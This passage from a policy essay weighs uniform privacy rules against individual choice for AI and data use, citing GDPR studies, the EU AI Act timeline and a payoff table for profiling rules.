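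*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, examines how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected websites' use of outside advertising and analytics companies. Shortly after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies. They were more likely to drop the smaller ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. In the short term, the privacy law therefore also strengthened the companies with the most data, though most of the change had faded by the end of 2018.

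The law reduced tracking. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz found that a company collecting data from online travel sites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers. But it could track the remaining people for longer, and each was worth more to advertisers, which made up for most of the lost revenue. One likely reason is that people who refused tracking had previously deleted their cookies, which made each of them look like a series of new visitors. Their refusal made everyone else's records clearer, so one person's privacy choice again changed what a company could learn about others.

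These studies mostly cover the first two years and concern apps and advertising, so they provide little evidence on what a rule on AI inferences would cost. The expected savings from loosening the rules are also uncertain. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a forecast of €5 billion by 2029, or about €11 per EU resident over the whole period.

### The case for leaving choices to individuals

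People want different things from AI, so a uniform rule disappoints some of them. For example, some will happily accept targeted advertising in return for a free chatbot, while others find the exchange offensive. Personalisation also has value, as the Alipay evidence showed, and a ban takes that away.

Collective bodies can also serve the wrong interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. The GDPR's early boost to Google and Facebook is consistent with this, though nobody has shown that the companies sought it. noyb raises a similar suspicion about the Omnibus, noting that Ireland chaired the Council's negotiations and hosts the European headquarters of most of the large American and Chinese AI companies. The negotiations therefore deserve scrutiny, but the other member states also had to agree.

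Legislation is slow too. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The EU published the law in July 2024, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A customer can switch chatbots in an afternoon. A bad rule also affects everyone until legislators change it, whereas a bad individual choice mainly hurts one person.

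Finally, collective decisions can be paternalistic, overriding people for their own good. They can also override people who want more protection. Kyi and colleagues tell companies that an assembly might let them collect more data than they get now from visitors who click "reject all". The assembly could then agree on behalf of someone who would have refused.

The charge of paternalism is strongest where the harm falls on the person choosing, as with a leaked chat log or a targeted advertisement. It doesn't apply to a ban on using AI to undress strangers in photographs, because the ban protects the stranger. It is also weaker where people have no effective choice for a rule to override. Nobody asked the job-seeker whether a company could estimate her plans from 400 other people's answers, so limiting such estimates takes no decision away from her.

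Companies can influence a regulator or an association, but without one they write the terms alone. Some safeguards can limit that influence. Cochrane and colleagues propose letting members leave an association and sue it if it breaks its duty of loyalty, and selecting an assembly's members at random makes it harder for a company to choose them. Collective action can also be fast. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about three weeks of the first abusive images, using powers they already had. Broad laws that give regulators such powers in advance can work faster than a new law for each product.

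### A common minimum with choice above it

Several designs keep individual choice but make it more effective. Suppose a shopping app wants to profile 100 customers to personalise its offers. Each customer who likes the profiling gains $3, and each who dislikes it loses $5.

| Rule | Total if 70 gain and 30 lose | Total if 50 gain and 50 lose |
|---|---|---|
| The app profiles everyone | $60 | −$100 |
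| The law bans profiling | $0 | $0 |
| Customers choose, but the app infers the same facts about those who refuse | $60 | −$100 |
| Customers choose, and the law bars inferences about those who refuse | $210 | $150 |

Choice alone achieves nothing here, because the app can still profile people who refuse. A ban protects them but denies everyone else the benefit. The best result comes from a rule that makes refusal effective and otherwise lets customers choose. Sun's model of insurance prices supports the same conclusion. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some customers would misjudge their own interests and regulators would miss some forbidden inferences.

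The proposal for data rights associations is structured similarly. Protections that can apply to everyone become a minimum, and members can negotiate payments or stricter terms beyond that. An assembly's decision could also be a default that individuals may change in either direction. This would answer the objection that a panel had consented for them, though companies would lose some of the simplicity that Kyi and colleagues promise.

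A minimum works best when one person's decision to go below it harms nobody else. People can safely choose to have their own chats stored for longer, but they can't reasonably waive safeguards against cyberattacks, because a model that helps one customer break into a hospital puts its patients at risk. For such harms, the rule has to apply to all customers, and they can choose only features that don't weaken it.
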